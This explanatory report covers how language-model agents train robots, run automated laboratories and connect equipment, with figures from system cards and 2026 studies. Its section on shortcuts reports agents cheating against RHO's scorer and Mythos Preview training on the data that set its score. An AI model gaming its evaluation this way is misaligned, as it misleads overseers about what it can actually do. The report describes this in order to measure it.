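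The engineer loads thousands of copies of the robot into the simulator from a file that describes its body, joints and motors. Every copy runs the same policy, a neural network whose inputs include the joint angles and the tilt of the body. The network starts with random settings, so at first all the robots fall over.

The engineer also has to write a reward function that scores how well the robot walks. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that should walk forward without falling. Each attempt lasts 16 seconds, or ends early if the body drops below a set height. The reward function adds points for forward progress and stability, and subtracts points for drifting sideways or falling.

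The sizes of these terms can determine whether the robot learns to walk. Suppose a robot gains 1 point per metre and loses 10 for a fall. Early in training, a robot that staggers forward for 2 metres and then falls scores −8, while one that stands still scores 0, so the training may produce a robot that stands still. If the robot loses only 1 point for a fall, staggering scores 1, and the training will favour attempts to walk.

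In each round of training, all the copies move for a fraction of a second with some random variation, and the software works out which movements led to more reward than expected. It then changes the network slightly to make those movements more likely. Over hundreds or thousands of rounds, the simulated robots progress from falling to staggering to walking.

A policy trained in a single simulated world can come to depend on details that the simulation gets wrong, such as a floor with slightly too much grip. Engineers therefore give each copy of the simulation different physics, a technique called domain randomisation. One robot might be 10% heavier, while another has weak motors, a slippery floor or a delay in its sensors. If the policy can walk under all these conditions, the real robot may be similar enough to one of them for the policy to work there too. Choosing the ranges takes judgement.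 If they are too narrow, the real robot may fall outside them, and if they are too wide, the policy may become overcautious or never learn to walk.

Finally, the engineer copies the finished network onto the real robot's computer and tries it. If the robot falls, the engineer changes the reward or the simulated physics and trains the policy again.

Simulation can produce experience much faster than real time. Suppose 2,048 copies of a simulated robot run at once, the number Fay and colleagues used in their search for robot hands, and each takes 25 steps per round. A legged robot needs 83 commands a second, so 25 steps are about 0.3 seconds of movement. After 1,500 rounds, each copy has moved for seven and a half minutes, and together the copies have 256 hours of experience. This takes 25 minutes if the computer completes one round per second. A single real robot would need nearly 11 days,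 plus time for somebody to pick it up after each fall, recharge it and repair it.

This advantage disappears if a large language model has to choose every movement, as it did in Galbot's simulation, where a 30-second walk took almost three hours to run. In ordinary policy training, the language model can run before the rounds begin and after they end.

### Where a language model enters

In Eureka (2023), a language model wrote the reward function. A separate program used it to train a policy, and the model then revised the reward function using statistics from the policy's attempts (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, *RHO*, 2026). In DrEureka (2024), which extended the method, the language model also chose the ranges for randomising the simulation's physics, and the researchers ran the resulting policies on real robots.

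Newer systems have language models do nearly all of the set-up. In Je-Gal and colleagues' method, a person describes the task and supplies a file describing the robot. A series of agents then defines the objective, measurements, constraints and reward, in that order, and another agent assembles the training code. The order matters because a reward for walking straight is useless if an earlier step left out the robot's sideways position. In simulated experiments, this method produced working policies more often than asking one model to write everything at once.

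Je-Gal and colleagues warn that code can run without errors and still train nothing useful. With the robot that stands still, for example, the simulator runs without crashing and the reward rises to zero. An agent that is good at ordinary programming may look for an error message when there is none.

### Anthropic's four-legged robot test

Anthropic has tested its own models on this kind of work. The system card for Claude 4 (2025), a document on the models' abilities and risks, describes a task in which a model must train a four-legged robot to match an expert's result within a limited training budget. Anthropic set the threshold score at 1 and reported results only for the easier variants. Claude Opus 4's best run scored 1.25, but most of its runs fell well short of the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4's best run scored 0.35.

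Later cards give the raw scores and a threshold of 12. The scores below are for the variant without hyperparameters (training settings such as the size of each change to the network).

| Model | System card | Best score | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | not given | 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | April 2026 | 19.48 | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 20.96 | 1.75 |
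| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 30.87 | 2.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | June 2026 | 24.73 | 2.06 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 29.54 | 2.46 |

The multiples are comparable across the whole table only if Anthropic kept the same threshold after 2025. They are also based on best scores, which depend partly on the number of attempts. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports that the model's median score also passed the threshold in two variants of the task, one of which had no reward function. So passing had gone from an exception in 2025 to the typical result by February 2026.

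Anthropic equates the threshold with four hours of human work. The score measures how well the robot performs, and the effort needed to improve it further could rise slowly or steeply, so a score of 2.46 times the threshold does not represent ten hours of work. The test is of little use for measuring the later models. In February Anthropic announced that it would discontinue the set of tasks, and it explains in the April card that the set no longer provides evidence that a model lacks the abilities Anthropic is concerned about. It still included this task in the April and June cards for comparison. The best score fell slightly between Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June, so the test shows no further progress over those months.

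For a hardware forecast, these results support the fairly narrow claim that a model can do about half a day of a specialist's training work when somebody has already chosen the robot and the measure of success. The cards don't describe any trial on a real robot.

### Separating learning from repeated attempts

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of robot work, with controls to check whether the agents learned from experience. Of the seven language models tested, five worked on 330 simulated tasks, which ranged from lifting a cube to sorting objects on cluttered tables. Three worked on five physical tasks with real robots. Claude Opus 5 was in both groups. The total running time was more than four years.

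In most of these tests, the agent wrote a control program for the robot, ran it, studied the failures and revised the program. It could save useful routines and written notes in a library for later tasks. The agent could also direct the robot live, choosing commands as it went, or fine-tune a vision-language-action model on recordings of successful programs.

More attempts alone make a success more likely, so a rising success rate does not prove that an agent is learning. Wang and colleagues therefore compared one long session with the best of three fresh sessions that each lasted a third as long. They also ran the agents with and without a library, and repeated most experiments three times to measure how much the results varied by chance. A separate program, which the agents could not change, scored the final policies on starting positions the agents had never seen.

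The long session helped most when the first success took longer to reach. On tasks with a hidden hardware fault, such as a miscalibrated arm, Opus 5 succeeded in 96.7% of trials after a one-hour session but only 30.6% with the best of three 20-minute sessions. Its first success typically took 28 minutes, so the short sessions usually ended before it. On the cluttered-table tasks, called RoboLab, GPT-5.6 Sol typically reached its first success in 21 minutes, and three 40-minute sessions did slightly better than one two-hour session (48.5% compared with 46.9%).

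Short experiments can understate what an agent can do in a longer session. On RoboLab, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 6.4% with the three short sessions and 30.1% with the long one. A trial with a 40-minute limit would have suggested that the model could barely do the work.

Libraries helped most when a model already succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time, adding 12 percentage points on average. They added only about 1 point when it succeeded more often and 3 points when it succeeded less often. The effect also depended on the library's contents. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% on RoboLab without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one written by Opus 5. A robotics company could therefore copy useful experience from one model to another in seconds, which it can't do with its engineers.

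An AI agent could also repeat a mistake across many attempts. In one experiment, Opus 5 had to write its own test of success and based it on 16 attempts. The test later gave 699 positive results, of which 91% were wrong. Because a positive result also ended the attempt, 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. That run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

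Opus 5's programs also did worse as the tests moved further from its practice. They succeeded in 87.8% of trials on familiar tasks with new starting positions, but in 59.7% when the researchers changed the scene or introduced a hardware fault. On new tasks, with instructions that the agent received only after practising, they succeeded in 33.3% of trials. In a new simulator with different robot commands, the success rate was 28.7%. Basic routines for gripping and moving transferred much better than complete solutions to particular tasks.

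When Opus 5 acted as a researcher and fine-tuned a vision-language-action model, the amount of simulated experience was a serious limit. The trained model nearly matched Opus 5's own programs on household tasks, at 94.0% compared with 94.4%, but fell behind on RoboLab, at 47.2% compared with 68.0%. RoboLab's slower simulator produced only about a seventh as many recordings per hour. On RoboLab tasks with fewer than 50 successful recordings, the trained model succeeded 20.8% of the time, and on those with at least 300 it succeeded 94.0% of the time. (Harder tasks also produce fewer successes to record, so more recordings might not close the whole gap.)

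In 30 of the 40 training sessions that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent never viewed an attempt by the policy it was training. One agent discovered that its training data reproduced only 4.37 of the 14.80 radians of arm movement that the original program had produced, an error that the usual measure of training progress had not revealed.

### Practice on real robots

Wang and colleagues ran the physical tests with a pair of robot arms on five tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, pushing a T-shaped block into position, turning a cup upright, stacking blocks and spelling "SEAR" with letters. The agents started with an empty library and could practise each task for up to 12 hours. They also had to learn to put everything back, for example by taking the banana out of the bowl. On four of the tasks, practice ended early after ten successes in a row. An operator then set up ten new scenes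 per task, and the agent's program had one try at each.

Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 70.2% across the five tasks, GPT-6 Astra's scored 41.4% and Opus 5's scored 35.6%, with half credit for partial success. Success in practice predicted these results poorly. Six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the six programs succeeded in all ten new scenes, and two succeeded in only four.

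The agents' practice was too easy because their own resets determined the starting positions. Opus 5 had to turn the T-shaped block by more than 90 degrees in 10 of its 64 practice starts, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. None of the operator's scenes was physically impossible. In 87 of the 116 failed or partly failed trials, the program stopped at a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen, typically after something had gone wrong once. Fable 5.1, for instance, limited the arm's reach to 49 centimetres, though tilting the gripper would have extended it to 56.

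This practice did not use a simulator, so better simulated physics would not have solved the problem. Someone other than the agent has to choose the test conditions.

Astra scored 88.0% when it directed the robot live, compared with 41.4% when it used a fixed program. It requested about one new camera image per arm movement and used an image to correct a mistake in at least 9 of 25 trials. Fable 5.1 scored about the same live as with a fixed program (66.4% and 70.2%), probably because it wrote scripts that issued 99% of its commands. Each result comes from a single practice run, and the live tests had only five scenes per task. But Wang and colleagues cite another recent study with the same pattern, in which agents that decided after each action succeeded 56% of the time, while programs written in advance succeeded 24% of the time.

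A live trial took a median of 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for a fixed program. At those speeds, 100 trials would take about 21 hours under live control and a little over 6 hours with a fixed program. Live control could suit an occasional awkward task, but a reliable program would be much more useful for an endurance test with thousands of repetitions.

### Three other ways to divide the work

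SimEX, ENPIRE and RHO also let agents improve robot programs or policies over many attempts. The three differ in how much people prepare and whether the attempts run in simulation or on real robots.

In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an image of a robot's workspace and had it build a rough simulation from existing 3D models. The agent then invented practice tasks, wrote a test for each, looked for weaknesses and improved a set of general tools for seeing and moving objects. Several agents did this in parallel and could read short descriptions of one another's experiments. The agent started work on the real robot only after this practice, with about ten minutes of robot time per task.

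ENPIRE did most of its learning on real robots rather than in simulation. Wang and colleagues report that its agents changed the training code for policies that ran on several two-armed robots, with some additional work in simulation. Hu and colleagues point out that long series of real trials like these depend on carefully engineered equipment that resets the scene, checks for success and monitors safety.

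In RHO, Elmaaroufi and colleagues had coding agents evolve a collection of robot control programs. An agent edited one version, ran it in a simulator and studied the errors, and the system kept the versions that did best on at least some tasks. On the main benchmarks, the final version needed no language model while the robot moved. After at most 63 rounds, the final version succeeded in 45.0% of 3,000 simulated trials with changed object positions or instructions, compared with 18.17% for the best earlier agent and 12.83% for a leading vision-language-action model.

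| System | What the agent does alone | What it relies on | How researchers test transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAR | Writes programs, controls the robot live or trains another model; learns to reset real scenes | Ready-made tools for vision and movement, an outside judge | Changed scenes, new tasks and a second simulator; separate tests on real robots with scenes set by an operator |
| SimEX | Builds the simulator, invents practice, writes tools and corrects the simulator | A basic scene template, 3D models, low-level robot controls and supervised real trials | A different simulator and 30 trials on a real robot |
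| ENPIRE | Revises training code using results from real robots | Equipment for resets, success checks and safety | Mainly qualitative evidence, including one case of transfer between tasks through a written summary |
| RHO | Rewrites a whole collection of control programs | A scoring program and basic controls | New positions and instructions in simulated benchmarks |

These agents' success rates can't be ranked against one another. In SEAR, Opus 5 scored over 90% on tasks from LIBERO-PRO, the same benchmark on which RHO scored 45.0%. But Opus 5 had an hour to write a program for each task, while RHO searched for one collection of programs to cover different tasks. Plotting the two scores on one graph would suggest rapid progress, but the gap may come only from this difference in the tests.

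SimEX is the most direct evidence that simulated practice by an agent can help on a real robot. Its programs succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials across towel folding, barcode scanning and plate handling, while the best competing method succeeded in 3. With only 30 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 95%, but chance is a poor explanation for such a large advantage over the competing methods.

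### Why simulated skills fail on real machines

Contact causes much of the simulation-to-reality gap. When a gripper touches an object, small differences in shape, stiffness or friction can determine whether the object stays put, slips or tips over. Simulators approximate contact forces, and soft materials such as towels are especially difficult to simulate. Grasping is already a weak point in simulation. Wang and colleagues found that the gripper had closed on air in 78% of the failed RoboLab attempts for which the program recorded the gripper's width. On the real robots, the gripper could also squeeze the banana too hard.

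Sensors also introduce errors. Opus 5's programs used an assumed camera position to convert pixels into locations, and when the researchers moved the simulated camera, success fell to 9%. The vision-language-action model that Opus 5 had trained still succeeded in 69% of trials after the same change. As noise in the robot's readings of its own joints increased, success fell from 73% to 4%. Because these faults were simulated, engineers can prepare for such problems in a simulator if they think to include them.

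Wear is harder to anticipate because the robot changes as it works. In SEAR, the gripper pads wore through during real practice, which changes the grip the agent has been learning to use. The researchers also simulated worn pads, and Opus 5's programs still succeeded in about 94% of trials. The programs may cope well with wear, or the simulated pads may have been much less worn than the real ones.

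Domain randomisation deals with the gap between simulation and reality by preparing a policy for many possible robots. An agent can also try to make the simulator more like its one real robot. In SimEX, the agent ran its program once on the robot, then replayed it in simulation. If the simulated robot behaved differently in a way that affected the outcome, the agent adjusted the simulator and replayed the program until the behaviour matched. It then tested several possible repairs in the corrected simulator. If any looked good enough, it chose one for the next real trial.

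If a robot drops a plate, for example, the cause might be a weak grip, a wrong estimate of the plate's edge or a sudden arm movement. Testing a fix for each on the real robot would take three more trials and perhaps three more plates. In the simulator, the agent can test all three fixes at once, so it learns more from each real trial. In terms of the substitution formula, recalibration lets cognitive work replace some experiments.

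The 26 successes in 30 trials suggest that this can work, but they come from the whole method, including the long practice before the first real trial. The comparison with other methods therefore doesn't isolate the effect of recalibration. The agent judged by eye whether the simulation matched the real behaviour, and corrected only what seemed relevant to the task. Correcting the friction of a plate, for example, would not teach it how fast the gripper's pads wear out. Hu and colleagues describe the simulator as a roughly correct laboratory and don't aim for an exact copy of the workspace.

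Some machines may be too hard to simulate even roughly. Wang and colleagues had Fable 5.1 teach a robot hand with 22 joints to type on a number pad. The hand learned to type about five digits a second after two and a half hours, with all the practice done on the real hand. The researchers later tried to simulate the hand accurately and found it hard. Typing suits real-world practice well because the pad registers each digit and nothing has to be reset between attempts.

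### Robot hours and human help

Suppose a laboratory has one robot and wants programs for 20 tasks. At SEAR's maximum of 12 hours of practice per task, the robot would need 240 hours. That is ten days if it can run day and night, or 30 eight-hour working days if a person has to be there. At SimEX's ten minutes per task, the robot would need 3 hours and 20 minutes. The two studies used different tasks. SimEX also needs many more hours of simulated practice first, but those can run on several computers at once.

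Resetting the scene affects the pace of development about as much as the agent's skill does. If engineers have to build special equipment for each reset, their work may take longer than the agent's practice. Suppose they need two weeks to build a reset device and a success check, and the agent then practises for 12 hours. Doubling the agent's learning speed would save only six hours.

Independent tests take much less time than practice. The operator prepared 50 test scenes for each SEAR agent, which at 3.8 minutes per trial take just over three hours of robot time, plus setup time. Practice could take up to 60 hours. Skipping the tests would save little time, and a laboratory could enter its next stage with a program that works only from easy starting positions.

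People also have to watch for agents taking shortcuts. In SEAR, Opus 5 read the exact shapes of objects from the simulator's files in 1,533 of 1,743 RoboLab runs. The rules allowed this, but a real robot has no such files. In their first attempts at RHO, Elmaaroufi and colleagues found agents cheating and had to separate the agents from the scoring program. In another of Anthropic's research tasks, Mythos Preview found the data that would determine its score and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic excluded such runs from its results. An agent that takes such a shortcut in robot training could pass every simulated test and still fail on a real robot.

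Even complete success at policy training would speed up only part of a hardware project. Suppose engineers on a 100-day project spend 15 days on simulation and training code, 5 days on trials with the real robot, and 80 days on designing, building and repairing the machine, none of which these agents attempted. If an agent cuts the 15 days to one, the project takes 86 days, a speed-up of 1.16. If a recalibrated simulator also cuts the 5 days of trials to one, the project takes 82 days, a speed-up of 1.22.

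## Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, machines run the experiments and software uses each result to choose the next one. The laboratory does physical work directly, whereas agents that train robots in simulation leave most of a project's physical work undone.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple example, in which a commercial laboratory robot tried to match the colour of a target liquid by mixing food colouring. The robot filled a small well with 250 microlitres of red, yellow and blue dye and water, and an instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Software compared the measurement with the target and chose the next mixture. Each run made 48 mixtures in about four hours with no human intervention.

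In half of the runs, the software used Bayesian optimisation, the usual method in such laboratories. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model predicts the outcome of any untried mixture and how uncertain that prediction is. The software then picks the mixture with the largest expected improvement. This could be one with a predicted outcome close to the target, or one with a very uncertain prediction. The robot makes it, the new measurement goes into the model, and the cycle starts again. The model needs initial data, so the first 12 mixtures in each of these runs were random.

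Software also has to translate each choice into instructions for the machines. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

### Counting experiments

The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number needed when an algorithm chooses the experiments. Suppose an engineer wants a glue that holds 50 kilograms. If a search through a fixed grid of recipes first finds one on the 120th test, and Bayesian optimisation finds one on the 20th, the acceleration factor is 120/20, or 6.

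The algorithm needs 20 tests where the grid needs 120, and this reduction is one way to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. Throughput, the number of experiments per day, is a separate measure. A robot that tests 40 recipes a day instead of 10 has four times the throughput, but it doesn't change how many tests either method needs.

The acceleration factor also doesn't measure how many days a search takes. If a laboratory has one test rig and each test takes a day, the grid takes 120 days and the algorithm takes 20. With ten rigs, the engineer could test ten of the grid's recipes at a time and finish in 12 days. The algorithm would still take 20 days, despite its acceleration factor of 6, because it needs each result before it can choose the next recipe.

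The algorithm could instead choose five recipes at a time. It would learn less from each test and might need 30 tests rather than 20. Its acceleration factor would fall to 4, but it would finish in six days. Counting the time spent building the automated system also lowers the speed-up. With a single rig, a month of construction would raise the algorithm's total from 20 days to 50, for a project speed-up of 2.4.

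### What the measured factors depend on

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 111 studies of automated laboratories and found that only about 40% included any performance comparison. It lists 33 acceleration factors, which range from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. Only seven come from physical experiments that used both the automated method and the method it was compared with. Another 19 come from simulated searches through tables of old results, and the other seven come from computer models. Laboratories with disappointing factors may also have been less likely to publish them.

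Adesiji and colleagues describe the typical result as six times faster than random sampling, but their list includes several reference methods. Sorting the 33 values by reference method gives this:

| Reference method | Number of values | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 2 to 100 | 5 |
| Grid or similar evenly spread sample | 6 | 2.5 to 61 | 35 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 1.4 to 20 | 6.5 |
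| Human researchers | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The studies also covered different problems, so the reference method may not explain all of the variation. The last row matters most for forecasting, because most laboratories currently rely on people to choose experiments, but it has the least data. One of its two values compares people with random choice. The other comes from a simulated problem with a single variable, temperature, where people needed 13 or 14 attempts and the algorithm needed ten.

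The review also describes a harder test, for which it gives no acceleration factor. The test compared Bayesian optimisation with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten dimensions to search. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. The algorithm had overtaken their average by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. A hardware team that can build only five prototypes might therefore do better with an experienced engineer than with Bayesian optimisation.

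The acceleration factor also depends on the target. In one study, an automated laboratory searched for the toughest version of a crossed barrel, a small 3D-printed structure with four design variables. The reference method tested each of 600 designs on a grid three times. The acceleration factor was 18 when the target was the grid's best result, and 56 when it was the best result the algorithm achieved within a time budget. Yet after equal numbers of tests, the algorithm's best structure was only about 1.2 times as tough as the reference method's.

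### The A-Lab and what it made

An automated laboratory can also analyse its results incorrectly. The best-known case is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

The A-Lab started with 58 target compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. For each target, machine-learning models generated recipes based on published ones. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces, ground up the products and measured them by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so software compared the measured pattern with the one expected for the target. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm generated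 a new recipe.

The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and reported that 37% worked. The initial recipes produced 35 of the 41 compounds the lab made, and recipes from an algorithm that learned from failures produced the other six.

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., March 2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. It argued that the software had misidentified most of the products, and that the rest were already known. The most common problem involved the order of the atoms. A calculation might predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regular positions. If the metals in the real product are scattered at random over those positions, it may be a known material, and X-ray diffraction sometimes can't distinguish the two. Leeman and colleagues thought this probably explained two-thirds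 of the claimed successes.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. But VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* quotes his concession that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples". (Refinement means fitting a proposed crystal structure to the X-ray pattern.)

*Nature* published a correction to the original paper in January 2026, according to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the laboratory's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After analysing the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. That makes 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%, compared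 with the original 71%.

The correction largely settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. The two groups still disagree strongly about identification, though peer reviewers checked the new analysis. The A-Lab's experiments took 17 days, but the correction came more than two years after the paper. This delay matters for forecasting because faster experiments don't help much if people then have to re-examine the results by hand.

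### Language models choose the experiments

The A-Lab and the early colour-mixing systems used specialised algorithms. In some newer laboratories, a general-purpose language model designs the experiments. The largest such project, by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, aimed to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This process makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, cell contents (lysate) and other chemicals.

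OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced the results in February, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives the details. GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each testing 78 recipes four times. A program rejected any design that the lab's machines couldn't carry out. The machines then mixed the ingredients, kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the protein. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. Six rounds over six months tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. The whole project tested about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates.

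The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake left every well with only glucose and ribose.

Costs fell sharply, but it is difficult to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Before the fourth round, it gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the $698 recipe. Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the lysate by then, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

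GPT-5 also didn't choose the amounts of lysate and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients, which account for more than 90% of the older recipe's cost. The machines added the same amount of each to every well, less than the older recipe used. By the published figures, the new mixture cost about 23% less per litre, mostly because of these smaller amounts, and the higher yield accounts for the rest of the 40% saving. GPT-5's choice of other ingredients may have kept the yield high despite the smaller amounts, but nobody ran the older recipe alongside the new one with the same DNA and lysate.

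People still did a lot of the work. They prepared and loaded the chemicals, wrote all the programs for the machines, bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and changed solutions that the machines dispensed unevenly. They also tested the best recipes by hand in small tubes. The $422 figure comes from those tubes, where the recipe yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre, compared with 0.29 in the automated plates. Most recipes yield more in tubes because the reactions get more oxygen, so a search in plates can favour recipes that aren't the best in tubes.

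OpenAI notes that the project used only one protein and one cell-free system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins, it produced detectable amounts of nine. They believe that work at this scale and speed would have been impossible without an automated laboratory. But they report no parallel search by people or by a conventional algorithm, so their results can't provide an acceleration factor.

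The colour-mixing experiment does have such a comparison. Qin and colleagues gave the same three targets to Bayesian optimisation and to an agent based on Claude Opus 5. None of the researchers works for an AI developer, but two work for the company that makes the robot. The instructions to Claude referred only to inputs x and outputs y, so it couldn't use what it knew about colours, but it could write and run programs to analyse the results.

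| Target | Mixtures needed by Bayesian optimisation | Mixtures needed by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | not matched in 48 | 11 |

Relative to Bayesian optimisation, Claude's acceleration factors were 2.1, 1.5 and more than 4. On the first target it needed 11 fewer mixtures, a saving of about 55 minutes.

Each method had only one run per target, so luck could have made a large difference. Claude also started more sensibly, trying an equal mixture of all four liquids and then each liquid alone, while Bayesian optimisation began with 12 random mixtures. Claude matched two of the targets in fewer than 12 mixtures. An engineer could easily give Bayesian optimisation a better start, which might shrink the gap.

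Still, Claude clearly learned from its results, which language models have not always done. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which researchers shuffled experimental results before showing them to language-model agents, and the agents often made the same choices anyway.

A language model can also supervise a conventional algorithm. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), the model set up Bayesian optimisation, left it to run, and stepped in when something needed interpretation. In one series of experiments it found and corrected a faulty measurement, though the final result was just outside the target range. In another, the yield of a chemical process rose from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments in five days. The increase is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many experiments another method would have needed.

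### Connecting the equipment

Somebody has to connect the machines before any of these loops can run. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* says this usually takes weeks or months, and claims that the standard, released to selected partners in August 2026, reduces it to "hours or minutes".

The standard is based on drivers, which are programs that translate between a computer and a device. Every driver offers the same basic commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. Users can add, in ordinary language, facts that an agent couldn't learn from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. For fast or long operations, the agent can write a script that runs without calling the model at each step.

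The evidence for the time saving comes from the partners' own reports, which noze's *Model Hardware Standard* summarises. At Carnegie Mellon University, researchers took about eight hours to connect a pipetting machine, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras, spread over three computers, a job that would usually take an equipment supplier several weeks. At the University of Washington, a doctoral student connected six instruments in under a week. At the Janelia research campus, where the standard originated, adding a camera to a microscope used to take days and now takes minutes.

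There is a good example of "hours", but "minutes" describes adding one device to a system that already uses the standard. The Carnegie Mellon comparison is with the usual time for such work, not with a second team connecting the same equipment in the old way. The reports also don't separate the effect of the standard from that of the coding agent. Before the standard existed, Claude had already connected a laptop to a robot dog within minutes. As of 29 August, the specification was not public, so outsiders couldn't repeat any of this work.

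The partners also found problems that better connections don't solve. At the biotechnology company Genentech, bubbles in a liquid caused errors, and Claude kept retrying in the same well, which made more bubbles. Like the novices in the biology trial, it needed someone to tell it what had physically gone wrong. At QuEra, a quantum-computing company, Claude often stopped to ask permission, and some experiments sat idle overnight.

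As with the robot dog, a laboratory saves this time only when it connects new equipment. If a 130-day project includes 15 days of connection work, cutting that work to one day makes the whole project 1.12 times as fast.

### When every test needs a new part

QuEra's work is the closest of these examples to robotics because Claude was improving a machine. The company's lasers must hold a precise frequency, and four specialists had spent several months on a program to restore it after a disturbance. That program worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds. Claude rewrote it over hundreds of unattended attempts, and the new version worked in 695 of 700 trials and usually took a few seconds. In a separate search, Claude adjusted 12 control settings through 363 experiments in 16 hours and reduced the remaining error by about 90%.

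Each of those 363 experiments took less than three minutes because it changed only settings. Much robotics work also involves only changing settings, such as those of a motor controller, a 3D printer or the force of a grip, so the automated laboratory approach should transfer to it fairly directly. But if each experiment had required printing a new robot hand for 12 hours, as Fay and colleagues did, a single printer would have needed about six months for all 363.

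Well plates make this difference even larger. Ginkgo's laboratory could test 78 recipes on one plate, with four copies of each, in a 20-hour incubation. Printing one copy each of 78 hand designs would take 39 days on a single printer. More printers would help, but each hand would still need its motors fitted, the rest of its assembly completed, and testing.

The crossed-barrel study shows that the loop can work with newly made parts, at least when each part is a single piece of plastic. In a follow-up study that Adesiji and colleagues list, an algorithm that started with information from engineering simulations needed a tenth as many tests as one that started without it. That saving matters far more than it would in a well plate, because each test uses up a printed part.

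Hardware teams may not make enough parts to get the full benefit of choosing experiments automatically. Adesiji and colleagues found that the advantage of automated over random choice tends to peak at 10 to 20 experiments per design variable. For a gripper with 12 variables, that means testing 120 to 240 grippers, while Enkera and colleagues printed 24 of their new designs. Differences between prints could require even more tests, since random variation in simulated searches sharply increased the number needed for complicated problems.

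An algorithm also searches only the options people give it. When the A-Lab failed to make some of its targets, researchers ground up the products by hand and reheated them at higher temperatures. This produced two more compounds, but the algorithm could not have chosen this step. An algorithm that varies the length and curve of a gripper's fingers will never suggest a suction cup, and many of the best hardware redesigns are changes of that kind. A language model could propose such a redesign, but the laboratory would then need a way to build it.

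The remaining possibility is to make each experiment faster. Hur and Lee are building an automated laboratory that will print metal samples, cut them, heat-treat them and examine them. Their agent will use quick measurements to predict the results of slow ones, and order a slow one only when the prediction is too uncertain. For example, a hardness test can often predict how much pulling force an alloy withstands. If the strength test took two days and 15 of 20 samples needed only the hardness test, strength testing would take 10 days instead of 40. This gain would not change the acceleration factor, because the number of samples stays the same.

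Hur and Lee have published a plan but no results yet. They warn that a hardness test can't detect pores inside the metal, and a part may break at those pores. The laboratory still has to print, cut and heat-treat every sample before testing it.

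## Hardware designed by AI

In 2026, language models designed complete circuit boards and small robots, which people then built. Several worked on the bench but still needed much more development to become products.

### From files to a product

A hardware design goes through roughly five steps before customers can buy the result. For a circuit board, they are as follows:

| Step | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
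|---|---|---|
| The files pass automatic checks | Every connection is present and no copper tracks are too close together | The circuit may do the wrong thing |
| A prototype works | One copy does its job on a bench | It may overheat or have a weak radio signal |
| The prototype passes electrical and thermal tests | Voltages, temperatures and signals stay within their limits | It may break safety or radio rules |
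| The product is certified | It meets the rules of the countries where the company will sell it | It may be hard to make consistently |
| A factory makes it in volume | Thousands of copies work, at an acceptable cost | It may wear out sooner than expected |

Mistakes become more expensive to fix with each step. An engineer can fix a missing connection in a design file within minutes, but the same fix after certification may require a new certificate as well as a new board.

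### Three devices from short instructions

In the best-known case from 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, which Anthropic announced in November. For the speakerphone, the team asked for a disc that connects to a computer by USB-C, with microphones, a speaker, Bluetooth and an antenna built into the board.

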